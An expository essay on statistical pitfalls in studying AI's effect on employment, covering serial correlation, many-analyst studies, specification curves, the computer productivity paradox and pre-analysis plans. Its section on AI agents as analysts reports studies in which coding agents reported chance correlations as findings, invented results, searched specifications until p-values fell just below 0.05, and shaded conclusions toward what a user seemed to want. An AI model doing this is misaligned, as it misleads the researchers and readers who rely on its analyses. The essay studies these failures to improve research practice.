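The remaining problem was serial correlation, which produces false findings. It means that a figure that is unusually high in one period tends to stay high in the next. After Bertrand and colleagues removed each state's permanent wage level and each year's national change, the correlation in what remained was 0.51 between consecutive years and 0.33 between years three apart.

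1. Suppose a local boom keeps a state's wages 3% above their usual level for six years.
2. The ordinary standard error treats those six years as six separate pieces of evidence that wages have risen, although there was only one boom.
3. A law usually stays in force once it starts. If the boom begins at about the same time as the law, most of the boom years fall after the law and very few before it, so they do not cancel out.
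4. Booms and slumps in 50 states offset one another to some extent, but less than the standard error assumes. The estimates therefore vary from one imaginary law to the next by more than their standard errors imply.

A false-positive rate of 44% means the estimates varied about two and a half times as much as their standard errors implied. If the 3-point standard error in the invented regional example were too small by the same factor, the correct standard error would be 7.5 points, and the p-value for the 7-point fall would rise from 0.02 to 0.35.

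Bertrand and colleagues checked this explanation by changing one feature of the test at a time. When the imaginary laws switched on and off in ten random years instead of staying in force, the false-positive rate fell to 5%. The rate was 26.5% for hours worked, which carry over less from year to year than wages do, and zero for year-to-year changes in wages, which have almost no serial correlation.

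The length of the series also mattered. The rates below come from a version of the experiment that redrew the 50 states at random for each trial.

| Years of data | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5% |
| 5 | 7.8% |
| 7 | 15% |
| 11 | 20% |
| 21 | 49% |

Adding years of data made the test less reliable, because each extra year added less information than the method assumed. Studies of AI and jobs often use monthly figures, which give dozens of periods in only a few years, and an occupation's employment usually changes very little from one month to the next. The risk of an unreliable test is therefore at least as great in these studies.

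At the time, few economists corrected for serial correlation. Bertrand and colleagues found 92 difference-in-differences papers published in six journals between 1990 and 2000, in which employment and wages were the most common outcomes. Serial correlation could have affected 65 of the papers, and only five of those tried to correct for it.

### What fixes it, and at what cost

Most of the successful remedies treat a state's whole history, rather than each year, as the unit of evidence. The table shows how several methods performed on the imaginary laws. The last column gives the chance of a significant result after the team added a 2% effect to the data.

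| Method | False positives, 50 states | False positives, 10 states | Detects a 2% effect, 50 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 49% | 44% | 66% |
| Assume a fixed rate of carry-over from year to year | 24% | not given | 66% |
| Resample whole states (block bootstrap) | 6.5% | 22.5% | 26% |
| Cluster standard errors by state | 6.3% | 8% | 27% |
| Average each state into one "before" and one "after" figure | 5.3% | 5.3% | 16% |

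Assuming a fixed rate of carry-over helps little, because estimates of the rate from short series are too low and wage shocks fade more slowly than a fixed rate implies. Clustering standard errors by state allows for any pattern of correlation over time within a state, and it works well with 50 states. Averaging the data into two periods works even with ten states, because the analyst can adjust the significance threshold for the small number of observations.

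The methods with accurate false positive rates have much lower statistical power. With ten states, averaging the data into two periods detected the 2% effect 6.5% of the time, barely more than the 5.3% of the time it reported an effect when there was none. A null result from such a test is almost no evidence about whether the effect exists. A study of AI that compares a few broad occupation groups may contain no more independent evidence than a study of ten states, however many workers are in the survey.

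In an earlier version of the paper, Bertrand and colleagues proposed using the placebo laws themselves as the test, a remedy that works with any number of states. The analyst estimates the effect of the real law and the "effects" of many imaginary ones in the same data. If 2% of the imaginary laws have estimates at least as large as the real law's, the p-value is 0.02. This method, called randomisation inference, needs no formula for the standard error.

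An economist could adapt this to AI by shuffling the exposure scores among occupations while keeping each occupation's employment history intact. But related occupations, such as programmers and data analysts, have similar exposure scores and also boom and slump together. Shuffling breaks up these clusters, so the shuffled gaps will be smaller than those that chance can produce with the real scores, and the p-value will be too low. An analyst can instead keep the real scores and use a made-up start date, a check that comes up again with the employment gap for young workers.

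### Trends and matched comparisons

Serial correlation is most severe when a series has no usual level to return to. In a random walk, each value equals the last one plus a random step, so the series can spend decades above or below its average. Two unrelated random walks often appear to rise and fall together. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated pairs of unrelated random walks with 50 observations each and regressed one on the other. About three quarters of these regressions showed a significant relationship at the 5% level.

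Economists call this spurious regression. The number of people using AI has risen every year since 2022, so a regression of almost any other drifting series on AI use could easily be statistically significant. Using changes instead of levels usually removes the problem, as it did for the imaginary laws. But a slow effect is only a very small part of each month's change, so it becomes harder to detect.

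Choosing a comparison group also gives analysts freedom. When an event affects a single state or country, researchers often build a synthetic control, a weighted average of unaffected places that followed the same path before the event. They must decide which earlier figures the average should match, such as the outcome in every year or only in some years. In *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2020) used simulations to show that this decision alone leaves considerable room to search for a significant result when the number of earlier periods is typical of published studies. The method therefore only partly takes the choice of comparison group out of the researcher's hands, despite its reputation for doing so.

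### One question, 146 teams

Placebo experiments measure the errors of a fixed method, but in practice analysts also choose the method. To see how much those choices matter, researchers give many teams the same dataset and question. In one well-known study, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence that they do and nine did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*.

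In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025) studied which choices cause the disagreement. They recruited 146 teams with experience in applied economics and paid up to 200 participants $2,000 each for finishing, whatever they found. Every team estimated how eligibility for DACA, a 2012 US programme that gave work permits to some immigrants who had arrived as children, affected the probability of working full-time. All used the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey.

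Each team did the task three times. In the first round, teams could use almost any method. In the second, the organisers defined exactly who belonged in the affected and comparison groups, and told the teams to compare the two groups' changes over time. In the third, the organisers kept that design and supplied data they had already cleaned. The interquartile range in the table is the width of the range containing the middle half of the estimates.

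| | Free choice | Shared design | Shared design and cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range, giving precise estimates more weight | 3.1 points | 4.0 points | 2.4 points |
| Interquartile range, unweighted | 3.7 points | 4.3 points | 2.7 points |
| Median estimate, unweighted | 3.0 points | 3.2 points | 5.0 points |
| Lowest and highest estimates | −5 and 66 points | −39 and 85 points | −81 and 65 points |
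| Share of estimates statistically significant | 78% | 60% | 64% |
| Interquartile range of sample sizes | 295,187 people | 29,144 people | 3 people |

In the first round, the middle half of the estimates ran from 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points. Most teams agreed that DACA had raised full-time work, but a policymaker could have heard that the effect was modest or that it was more than three times as large. The median standard error was 0.7 points, so if sampling error were the only uncertainty, the middle half of estimates from repeated surveys would span about 0.9 points. All the teams used the same survey, so the 3.7-point span came from their choices alone.

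The increase in the second round surprised the organisers, who had expected a shared design to bring the teams' results closer together. They read the teams' code and found that fewer than a third of the teams had built the affected group exactly as instructed. DACA required arrival in the US before a person's 16th birthday, but 21 teams included people who had arrived at 16. The rules also required people to have finished high school or to be military veterans. Four teams selected non-veterans, probably because they misread a code in the survey's documentation. The teams that followed the definition exactly were more likely to get the larger estimates that became typical in the third round.

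Huntington-Klein and Portner conclude that data cleaning, which rarely gets much attention in published papers, is a major source of variation. They recommend that journals require the cleaning code as well as the code for the final regression. The choice of control variables, which referees usually scrutinise, had little effect on the estimates in this task, even though the teams used 333 different sets of controls across 435 submissions. How a team entered a control made more difference, for example whether it modelled the effect of age as a straight line or estimated a separate effect for each year of age.

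The evidence on cleaning is only suggestive, though. The fall from 4.0 to 2.4 points was not statistically significant, and neither were the other planned tests for a change in the spread of estimates. Every team also did the rounds in the same order, so they had practised twice by the third. A separate group that repeated the free task three times would have shown how much of the convergence came from practice. The first-round instructions also left out the education rule by mistake, so some of the shift between rounds reflects a change in the question.

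Two results suggest that the disagreement was not due to a few weak teams. The researchers' experience and background did not predict their estimates, and a team's estimate in the first round had almost no correlation with its estimate in the third (0.02). The organisers also randomly assigned two thirds of the teams to review each other's work in pairs, and these teams' estimates agreed no more closely than those of the other teams.

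These teams had no reason to prefer a significant result, so their estimates show how much analysts can differ without trying to get a particular answer. Anyone choosing which estimate to publish could have picked from a wide range.

### AI agents as analysts

Studies with 146 human teams are slow and expensive. An AI agent (here, a language model that writes, runs and revises analysis code) can do the same task in minutes, so researchers can now repeat an analysis thousands of times. This also makes it much easier to search for a significant result.

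Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets, including the one on football referees. They fixed the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and left the other choices to the models. Another language model then audited the analyses and rejected a third for faults such as invented results. The results still varied widely. On a question about television news and political opinions, even the analyses that passed the audit gave both positive and negative effects.

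Much of this disagreement came from choices that the instructions left open. When Bertran and colleagues gave the agents one human team's written specification for the referee data, the new estimates clustered around that team's result. This suggests that agents could be used to check whether a paper describes its method fully enough for others to get the same answer.

Repeating the same request to the same model also produces variation. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models attempt one analysis of government appointments in a Canadian province, 480 times in total. Runs with identical settings often gave different estimates. Here too, most of the differences came from data preparation, because the code sorted records, handled missing values or selected files differently. Most runs found no significant relationship, as the human analyst had, but a few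 found one.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which 150 AI agents tested six hypotheses about trading in one large US investment fund. A single choice of method could account for almost all of the variation in the estimates. Review by other agents left the spread almost unchanged, as peer review had among the human economists.

The range of answers from AI agents can differ from the human range. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, compared 158 runs of GPT-5.2 with the work of 164 human teams who had tested six hypotheses about a European futures market. For five of the six, the middle 80% of estimates covered a narrower range among the AI runs than among the human teams. For the yearly change in market efficiency, for example, the AI range was 7.5 percentage points wide and the human range was 27.3. The exception was the share of clients' trades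 made through market orders, where the AI range was 120 points wide and the human range was 2.5.

The AI estimates varied less than the human ones, mainly because the model repeatedly made the same choices. It usually fitted a straight-line trend, seldom used daily data and rarely removed outliers. Similar AI estimates therefore mostly reflect one model's repeated choices and are not independent confirmations of a result. On the more complex hypotheses, the median AI estimate also differed from the median human estimate. Huang and colleagues do not assume that the human answers were right, and they discuss a case where the model may have avoided a human mistake.

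This experiment could show little about whether agents select favourable results. The trading data were confidential, so the model received only a description of them and wrote code that ran elsewhere. It could try again if the code failed or left results missing, but it could not search the data for patterns.

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski simulated 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six behaviours, all random noise, and asked an agent, Claude Code, whether there were any interesting patterns. The agent compared the variables in pairs and reported the strongest result, that better-educated people had fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. When Kucharski pointed out that it had compared a lot of things, the agent applied a Bonferroni correction for about 25 tests, which raised the p-value to 0.475, and withdrew the finding. In 25 independent tests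 of pure noise, at least one p-value would be 0.019 or lower 38% of the time.

A new session with the same data then produced different patterns, each with a ready explanation. The strongest was that women had twice as many leisure activities as men, with a p-value of 0.0001. Eleven variables make 55 pairs, and this result would still have been significant after a Bonferroni correction for 55 tests. Either it was a rare fluke or the data violated an assumption of the test, so a routine correction would not have protected the user.

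Kucharski's request was open-ended, and an agent with a specific question might behave better. Asher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, ran 640 sessions with two coding agents on data from four published papers that had found no significant effect. When a user openly asked for significant results, both agents refused and called the request misconduct. Bertran and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that models can still tailor their conclusions to what a researcher seems to want.

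Their own experiment supports both observations. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed its conclusions only modestly, but encouraging it to look for supporting results changed them a lot. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most encouraging instructions than under the most sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. The audit rejected more than half of the runs with such encouragement, which reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

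*Inference after coding agents* (2026) gives more direct evidence of searching. It used a comparison of fast-food employment in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and neighbouring Pennsylvania. The coding agents' p-values bunched just below 0.05, a typical sign of selection, since nothing in the data makes 0.049 more likely than 0.051. Most of the bunching came from trying other specifications, including other ways to measure employment. The agents also seemed to consider whether a choice was sensible, and their behaviour varied with the model and the task. In one case, a Claude model explicitly refused to pick the most compelling finding.

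These experiments used models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer models may search less or make their searching harder to detect. For studies of AI and jobs, the ease of running many specifications matters more than how any one model behaves. An economist can now have a model run all 2,160 specifications from the earlier table in an afternoon, without having to remember or report how many results it returned.

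### Showing every specification at once

A specification curve shows how an estimate varies with the analyst's choices. The analyst lists every defensible combination of choices, runs them all, and plots the estimates from lowest to highest. Marks beneath each estimate show which outcome, controls and sample produced it. Multiverse analysis, a related approach, puts more emphasis on different ways to prepare the data.

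The specification curve shows how much the result depends on the analyst's choices, but not whether the whole pattern could be due to chance. Counting the significant results doesn't show this either, because overlapping specifications tend to be significant together. *Specification Curve Analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) proposes a joint test for the entire curve.

1. Summarise the real curve in one number, such as the median estimate or the number of specifications that are significant in one direction.
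2. Create a dataset in which there is no effect. In an experiment, the analyst can shuffle who received the treatment. With observational data, the analyst can subtract the estimated effect from the outcome and then resample.
3. Run every specification on the new dataset and calculate the same summary number.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these no-effect datasets whose summary is at least as extreme as the real one.

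Suppose 400 of the 2,160 specifications show a significant fall in exposed employment, compared with the 54 expected if AI had no effect. If 90 of 1,000 no-effect datasets contain at least 400 significant results in one direction, the joint p-value is 0.09, so the evidence is weaker than the gap between 400 and 54 suggests. The test accounts for the overlap between specifications because it runs all of them on each no-effect dataset. These datasets need to keep each occupation's history whole, or serial correlation will make the p-value too low, as it did for the imaginary laws.

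The main objection is that a curve gives poor specifications as much weight as good ones. Huntington-Klein and Portner note that such exercises cover only the decisions the organisers thought of and "treat all combinations equally". In the earlier table, only one of the four sets of controls includes remote work. If remote work explains the gap between exposed and other occupations, only the 540 specifications that control for it are right. The median of the curve would come from the other 1,620, and the agreement among them would look like robustness.

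Equal weighting can also hide a real effect. If AI has reduced employment only at ages 22 to 25, one sixth of the specifications measure employment in that group. Most of the others would show little or no effect, and the median could be close to zero. A researcher who wanted to cast doubt on a finding could add weak specifications to the list.

Researchers can instead weight each specification by how often independent analysts choose it, as Huang and colleagues do when they compare human and AI choices. This removes combinations that nobody would use, though a popular choice can still be a bad one. It is often more useful to find the choice that changes the estimates most, show the results separately for each option, and debate that choice on its merits. In the experiment with 150 agents, this would have explained most of the disagreement.

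Someone also has to list the options that a multiverse analysis will cover. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes how a researcher gave Claude Code one of her own studies and asked for a multiverse analysis with very little guidance. The agent varied the random effects and interactions in the statistical model and proposed varying the Bayesian prior. Those are reasonable choices, but a list of only modelling choices would leave out data preparation, which the human teams handled differently.

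### Agreement and accuracy

Bertrand and colleagues could call their findings false because they knew the laws did not exist. Nobody knows the true effect of DACA on full-time work, so we can tell from the 146 teams' estimates how much the teams disagreed, but not how far they were from the truth. The third-round estimates clustered around 5 percentage points, but they could all be wrong. If the comparison group's employment would have followed a different path from the eligible group's even without DACA, every team that used the shared design would have the same bias.

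Random placebo laws also cannot reveal bias from other causes of wage changes. The computer chose the states at random, so the laws had no systematic connection with recessions, migration or anything else that affects wages. Bertrand and colleagues say they set such biases aside to study standard errors. But real technologies do not arrive at random. If high interest rates had cut hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI, the resulting gap in hiring between those occupations and others would be larger than almost any random placebo could produce. It would also appear across most of a specification curve, and 146 careful teams might agree on its size.

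Researchers could learn more by combining the designs. Bertrand and colleagues added a known 2% effect to real wages to see how often each method would detect it. An organiser could make copies of occupational employment figures, add a known effect to some, leave others unchanged, and give them to many human and AI analysts. A third set of copies could contain a fall in employment that follows interest rates rather than AI exposure. The results would show how often analysts report an effect that isn't there, miss a real one, or attribute another cause's effect to AI.

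## The search for the computer's effect on wages and productivity

The computer is the best-documented earlier case of economists looking for a new technology's effects in aggregate statistics. They disagreed for more than two decades about how it affected wages and productivity, and much of the disagreement came from a few choices of method.

### The Solow paradox

In July 1987 the growth economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In a longer passage that Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) quote in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, Solow also wrote that productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including in Japan, during this supposed revolution. Economists call the combination of spreading computers and slowing productivity growth the Solow paradox.

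According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, US output per hour grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997. Computers did not start the slowdown, since very few workers used one when it began. The puzzle was that growth did not recover as computers spread.

One common answer was that computers were still too small a share of the economy's capital to matter. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviewed this answer and several others. Other economists turned to data on individual workers, where an effect should be easier to see.

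### Do computer users earn more?

*How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (Krueger, 1991) compared the hourly pay of workers who used a computer at work with that of workers who did not. The data covered about 13,000 workers in each of two years and came from the October 1984 and October 1989 rounds of the Current Population Survey, the household survey in which Bertrand and colleagues later tested for effects of imaginary laws. The share of people who used a computer at work rose from 25% to 37% between the two rounds.

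| Controls | Computer premium, 1984 | Computer premium, 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| Education, experience, sex, union membership and other characteristics | 18.5% | 20.6% |
| The same, plus 8 broad occupations | 15.0% | 17.6% |
| The same, but with 44 narrower occupations | 11.3% | 13.9% |
| The same, plus 48 industries | 9.0% | 11.4% |

Krueger summarised the wage premium for using a computer at work as roughly 10 to 15%. Chance could not explain it, since even the smallest 1989 estimate was 13 times its standard error. But the premium shrank with every set of controls, which suggests that controlling for factors the survey did not measure might shrink it further. Not every control is appropriate, however, and Krueger pointed out that computer skills may help someone get into a better-paid occupation, in which case controlling for occupation removes part of the effect.

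Krueger tested in several ways whether computer users would have earned more anyway. People who used a computer only at work earned about 18% more than those who used none, while people who used one only at home earned about 7% more. Among secretaries, computer users earned 6% more in 1984 and 9% more in 1989. In another survey, of young workers with only a high-school education, the premium was about 12%, and controlling for test scores and grades barely changed it. Krueger tentatively concluded that using a computer raised pay.

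Other results were less reassuring. A comparison of people born in different years gave a premium of about 29%, but this rose to about 45% when Krueger used a different set of age controls. Among computer tasks in 1989, e-mail had the highest premium. Krueger thought this probably reflected its use by senior executives, whose high pay had other causes.

Educated workers used computers more than other workers did, so if computers raised their users' pay, the spread of computers would widen the pay gap between educated and less educated workers. Krueger calculated that this effect could account for a third to a half of the growth in the pay advantage from education between 1984 and 1989.

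### The pencil test

DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, used German surveys that asked workers about many tools. They confirmed that German computer users earned a wage premium similar to the American one. They then ran the same regression with pencils, calculators, telephones and sitting down at work, each in place of computers. In the 1991–92 survey, the computer premium was about 17 log points (roughly 17%), and each of the other four was between about 13 and 15.

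Hardly anyone believes that German employers paid 13% more for skill with a pencil. Almost every worker could use one, so the skill was not scarce. The result is easier to interpret if one splits a measured premium into two parts:

measured premium = effect of using the tool + extra pay its users would have earned anyway

Using a pencil has almost no effect on wages, so nearly all of the 13 log points must come from differences between workers or their jobs that the controls missed.

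The pencil test shows that this regression can produce a premium of about the reported size when the tool has no effect, so the computer premium alone is weak evidence that computers raise pay. Subtracting the pencil premium from the computer premium (17 − 13 = 4 log points) would give the true effect of computers only if computer users would have earned the same extra pay as pencil users without computers.

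Epidemiologists call a test like this a negative control. It can expose confounding, which pre-registration, new data and random placebo laws can all miss. The pencil premium, for example, appeared in all three waves of the German survey, from 1979 to 1992. Pencils are informative because much the same kinds of workers used pencils and computers.

A negative control for AI would need to be something common in the same occupations that cannot have reduced hiring since 2022, such as spreadsheet use in 2000. If the share of an occupation's workers who used a spreadsheet in 2000 predicted recent employment losses as well as an AI exposure measure did, the exposure result would be much less convincing.

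### Replies to the pencil test

One reply to the pencil test is Lang's argument, summarised in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener, 2007), that computers can change wages without firms paying people for using them. Suppose computers make engineers more valuable and firms raise the pay of all engineers, including those who do not use a computer. A comparison of users and non-users within engineering would then find no premium, even though computers had raised engineers' pay.

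In *Computing Inequality*, Autor, Katz and Krueger (1997) studied the demand for skilled workers instead of the pay of computer users. They estimated that the spread of computers might explain 30 to 50% of the increase in the growth rate of relative demand for skilled workers since 1970. This approach avoids the pencil objection to wage premiums for individual computer users, but industries that buy many computers may also differ from others in ways that affect whom they hire.

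The timing also fits poorly with a large effect. Handel found in *Computers and the Wage Structure* that most of the growth in wage inequality since 1979 came in the early 1980s, which seems too early for computers to have been the main cause. In 1984, fewer than 10% of US workplaces had a personal computer. But a quarter of workers already used some kind of computer that year, including terminals connected to larger machines, so the timing does not rule out a large effect.

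Spitz-Oener repeated the pencil test on the 1998–99 wave of the German survey. The pencil premium was only 5.7% before any controls and was no longer statistically significant after controls for personal characteristics and the tasks people did at work. With similar controls, the computer premium was still about 12 log points, and it fell to about 8 after further controls, including 77 occupations. Spitz-Oener's explanation is that computers, unlike pencils, had shifted their users towards analysis and dealing with people, which employers paid more for.

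This is weaker support for the computer premium than it first appears. In 1979, pencil users and computer users worked in similar occupations, but by 1998–99, 92% of workers used a pencil, including many mechanics, masons and nurses. Using a pencil no longer indicated a desk job, so it was no longer a good negative control. Sitting down at work, an equally implausible cause of higher pay, still had a significant premium.

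Studies that follow the same workers over time can control for permanent differences between people, but they gave conflicting results in Britain and France. Their estimates also depend on the few workers who start or stop using a computer. If firms rarely cut pay, someone who stops using a computer will keep their old wage, and the study will understate any effect. Spitz-Oener observes that research nearly stopped after the pencil result, although that result had not shown that the computer premium was entirely spurious.

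### How the national figures could miss an effect

If computers did raise their users' pay by making them more productive, the gain should also appear in national productivity. Krueger argued that other changes could easily hide it. About 35% of workers used a computer, so a gain of 10 to 15% for each of them would raise average pay by only 3.5 to 5.3%. Spread over at least a decade, that is at most about half a percentage point a year.

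A rough calculation shows why the productivity statistics of 1987 were weak evidence that computers had little effect. Suppose annual productivity growth varies independently from year to year, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two ten-year averages then has a standard error of about 0.67 points. If computers raised annual growth by 0.4 points, a comparison of the decades before and after their arrival would detect the increase only about 9% of the time.

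### The acceleration after 1995

US output per hour grew by 1.4% a year from 1987 to 1995 and by almost 2.8% a year over the next four years. Gordon (2000) reports in *Was the Economy of the 1990s a New One?* that Solow had by then accepted that the paradox was obsolete. Gordon agreed that productivity had accelerated, but argued that nearly all of the lasting improvement was in making computers and other durable goods, such as machinery and vehicles. He saw almost no gain in most of the economy, which used computers but did not make them.

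Gordon chose to look separately at the economy without durable manufacturing and to subtract part of the growth as a temporary effect of the economic boom. The table shows how much each choice matters, using his figures for private businesses outside farming. Both columns allow for changes in price measurement and in the skills of the workforce.

| Part of the economy | Acceleration, without subtracting the boom | Acceleration, after subtracting the boom |
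|---|---|---|
| All | 1.16 points | 0.62 points |
| Without computer manufacturing | 0.98 points | 0.43 points |
| Without any durable manufacturing | 0.67 points | 0.05 points |

Excluding durable manufacturing still leaves an acceleration of 0.67 points, and subtracting the boom still leaves 0.62. Only doing both brings the acceleration close to zero. The adjustment for the boom was harder to defend in 2000, because nobody could yet know how much of the growth would last.

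Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, attributed more of the acceleration to the use of computers. In Gordon's summary of their estimates, growth in computer equipment per worker added 0.33 points. Their method, growth accounting, multiplies the growth in computer equipment by that equipment's share of income. This assumes that firms buy computers only when they expect them to earn a normal return. The method would have recorded a contribution even if firms had wasted their money on computers, so it cannot test whether using them paid off.

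Stiroh (2002), in *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*, tested this more directly by comparing industries that used information technology (IT) heavily with those that used it less, and found that productivity accelerated more in the heavy users. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that leaving out durable manufacturing made this difference somewhat smaller with 1987–95 as the comparison period but larger with 1977–95. An economist who wanted to confirm or reject Gordon's argument could therefore have chosen a base period that gave some support.

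### Twenty-eight industries

Acemoglu and colleagues tracked output per worker in 387 US manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009 and ranked the industries by the share of investment that went to computers. In an industry with a computer share one standard deviation above average, productivity grew faster by about 10 log points per decade. They then removed the 28 industries that made computers and related electronics. In the remaining 359, the advantage was only a few points at its peak in the late 1990s, and it had disappeared by 2009.

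A few industries can matter this much because of how statisticians measure computer output. They divide spending on computers by a price index that counts a faster machine at the same price as a price cut. Gordon reports that computer prices measured this way fell by about 31% a year in 1996–99. If spending stays the same, a 31% fall in prices raises real output by 45%. Computers made up about 1.3% of spending in the private economy, but growth at that rate would add almost 0.6 percentage points to its annual output growth.

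An estimate of the computer's total effect on productivity should include computer makers, but an estimate of how much other firms gained from using computers should exclude them. Computer makers use a lot of IT themselves, so including them would make heavy IT users look productive when the progress was actually in the computers they sold.

The result also depended on how the team measured IT use. They tried a measure based on a survey of 17 advanced technologies, such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools, in 120 industries outside computer manufacturing. Industries that used more of these technologies did have faster productivity growth in the 1980s and 1990s, although the advantage stopped growing after 1999.

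Acemoglu and colleagues then looked at output and employment separately. If IT had cut costs, the industries that used it heavily should have expanded. Instead, their output fell relative to other industries in the 1990s, and output per worker rose only because their employment fell even faster. This could happen if something other than IT was shrinking these industries and their least productive factories closed first. A researcher who looked only at output per worker could mistake that for a gain from technology.

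The study is also limited to manufacturing, and the gains may have been in shops, banks or offices. Like any comparison of heavy and light users, it would miss a gain that all industries shared.

### What more years of data settled

Gordon had expected productivity growth to be slower in the five years after 2000, but it stayed fast through the 2001 recession and until about 2004. A temporary effect of the boom should have disappeared when the boom ended, so Gordon's adjustment for it was probably too large. Later data also supported the finding that computer manufacturing made a major contribution to productivity growth, which neither side had disputed.

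The gains from using computers are still in dispute. Productivity growth fell by half or more after the mid-2000s, even though computers and the internet continued to spread. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson called this a return of the Solow paradox. By then, about 30 years after Solow's remark, economists had several times as much data, but they could not use the extra years of national figures to separate the effect of using computers from the effects of everything else that had changed.

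Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that productivity figures can be weak even when a new technology has great promise, because an economy needs time to reorganise around it. The years between the arrival of office computers and the point when productivity growth accelerated in 1995 fit this view. But a delay of unspecified length can explain any disappointing figure, so the argument is testable only if someone predicts the size and timing of the gains in advance.

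## Writing the analysis down in advance

An economist who predicts the size and timing of a technology's effect can still choose how to measure it once the figures arrive. A pre-analysis plan removes most of that choice. It is a dated document in which researchers fix their hypotheses, data and tests before they can know the results. According to *10 Things to Know About Pre-Analysis Plans*, a guide from the governance research network EGAP, researchers usually register the plan on a third-party website so readers can compare it with the finished paper.

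A plan for a study of AI and jobs would set the outcome, exposure measure, age group, start date and controls, which are the choices behind the 2,160 specifications counted earlier. It would also give the expected direction of the effect, the end date, the statistical test, the method for calculating standard errors and the rules for excluding data.

Ofosu and Posner (2021), in *Pre-Analysis Plans*, use a test from the economist Benjamin Olken to judge whether a plan is precise enough. Two programmers given the plan should be able to prepare the main variables without asking questions and get the same answer. "Employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs" would fail, because each programmer would have to decide which ages and jobs to include.

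A complete plan prevents the forking paths problem described earlier, because the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Readers can also see from the plan how many tests to correct for.

Researchers can still explore the data if they label those results as exploratory. Sarfati and Vilfort (2025), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, show how to adjust such results based on why researchers added them. Suppose an analyst runs one extra test, finds a fall of 7 points with a standard error of 3, and reports it only because it is significant at the 5% level. If AI had no effect, 5% of such estimates would be significant, and about 2% would be at least as extreme as this one. So 39% of the reported estimates would be at least this extreme, and the adjusted p-value is 0.39 instead of 0.02. No adjustment is necessary if the analyst added the test for a reason unrelated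 to the data, such as the arrival of a new statistical method.

### Proving that the plan came first

In an experiment, the data don't exist until the researchers collect them. But anyone can download last year's employment figures, find a gap, write a plan that fits it and register the plan the next day. The date on the plan would be genuine, but it wouldn't show that the plan was written before its author saw the data.

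This is one reason why most plans in economics are for experiments, although about 80% of the empirical papers in three leading journals between 2005 and 2011 were not experimental. Burlig (2018), in *Improving transparency in observational social science research*, describes three situations in which a plan for an observational study can be credible:

- **The researchers collect their own data**, for example by surveying firms about their use of AI.
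- **The event or the data release is still to come.** Statistical agencies often announce release dates in advance and publish their questionnaires, so researchers can write a detailed plan before the figures exist.
- **Access to the data is restricted.** An application to use tax or payroll records leaves a dated paper trail, and researchers can register the plan before they get access. For data on sale, Burlig suggests attaching a receipt dated after the plan.

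Burlig considers filling in an online form before a free download too small a barrier to count. She also does not want journals to require analysis plans for all observational research, since much good work uses public data that already exist.

Restricted access can show that an analyst has not explored the records, but in studies of AI, other teams may already have published results from the same records. An analyst who has read that payroll data show a fall at ages 22 to 25 can write a plan to test for that fall. The outcome would be uncertain only if the test used data from a later period.

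### Neumark's study of the minimum wage

When Burlig wrote, David Neumark's *The Employment Effects of Recent Minimum Wage Increases* (2001) was the only published observational study in economics known to have a credible plan. Economists in the 1990s disagreed about whether minimum wages reduce employment, and particular authors tended to keep finding the same answer. Neumark suspected that researchers, himself included, might be unintentionally choosing specifications that fitted their expectations.

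The journal *Industrial Relations* invited researchers on different sides of the minimum wage debate to design studies for data not yet available, and to have the designs refereed before anyone ran them. Some prominent researchers declined, but Neumark accepted. The federal minimum wage had risen from $4.25 to $4.75 an hour in October 1996 and was due to reach $5.15 in September 1997. In April 1997 the Census Bureau told him that it would release the October 1996 file of the Current Population Survey at the end of May. He submitted his design before that release, revised it in May 1998 in response to the referees' comments, and only then downloaded the data.

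The release date is good evidence that the original design came first. But by May 1998 the first file had been public for about a year, so readers have to take Neumark's word that he had not looked at it before revising the design. He offered to send readers both versions.

The design compared employment rates across the 50 states and Washington, D.C., in the last three months of each year from 1995 to 1998. Neumark used two measures of the minimum wage, one from each side of the debate. His own earlier work had used the minimum wage relative to the average wage. David Card, who had found no job losses, had used the share of young workers earning less than the new minimum. Neumark also predicted that any job losses would be clearest among less educated young people who had left school.

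| Group | Employment change for a 10% higher minimum wage | p-value, Neumark's earlier measure | p-value, Card's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All aged 16–19 | +0.6% | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| All aged 16–24 | −1.5% | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Out of school, at most high school, 16–24 | −3.1% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Out of school, at most high school, 20–24 | −1.4% | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Out of school, did not finish high school, 16–24 | too imprecise | too imprecise | 0.004 |
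| Out of school, did not finish high school, 20–24 | too imprecise | too imprecise | 0.18 |

These figures combine the effect in the year of an increase with the effect a year later. Neumark put more weight on the later effect. On his earlier measure, that effect was negative and significant for the third group in the table. He concluded that the increases had reduced employment among less skilled young people, as he had predicted, but not among teenagers as a whole.

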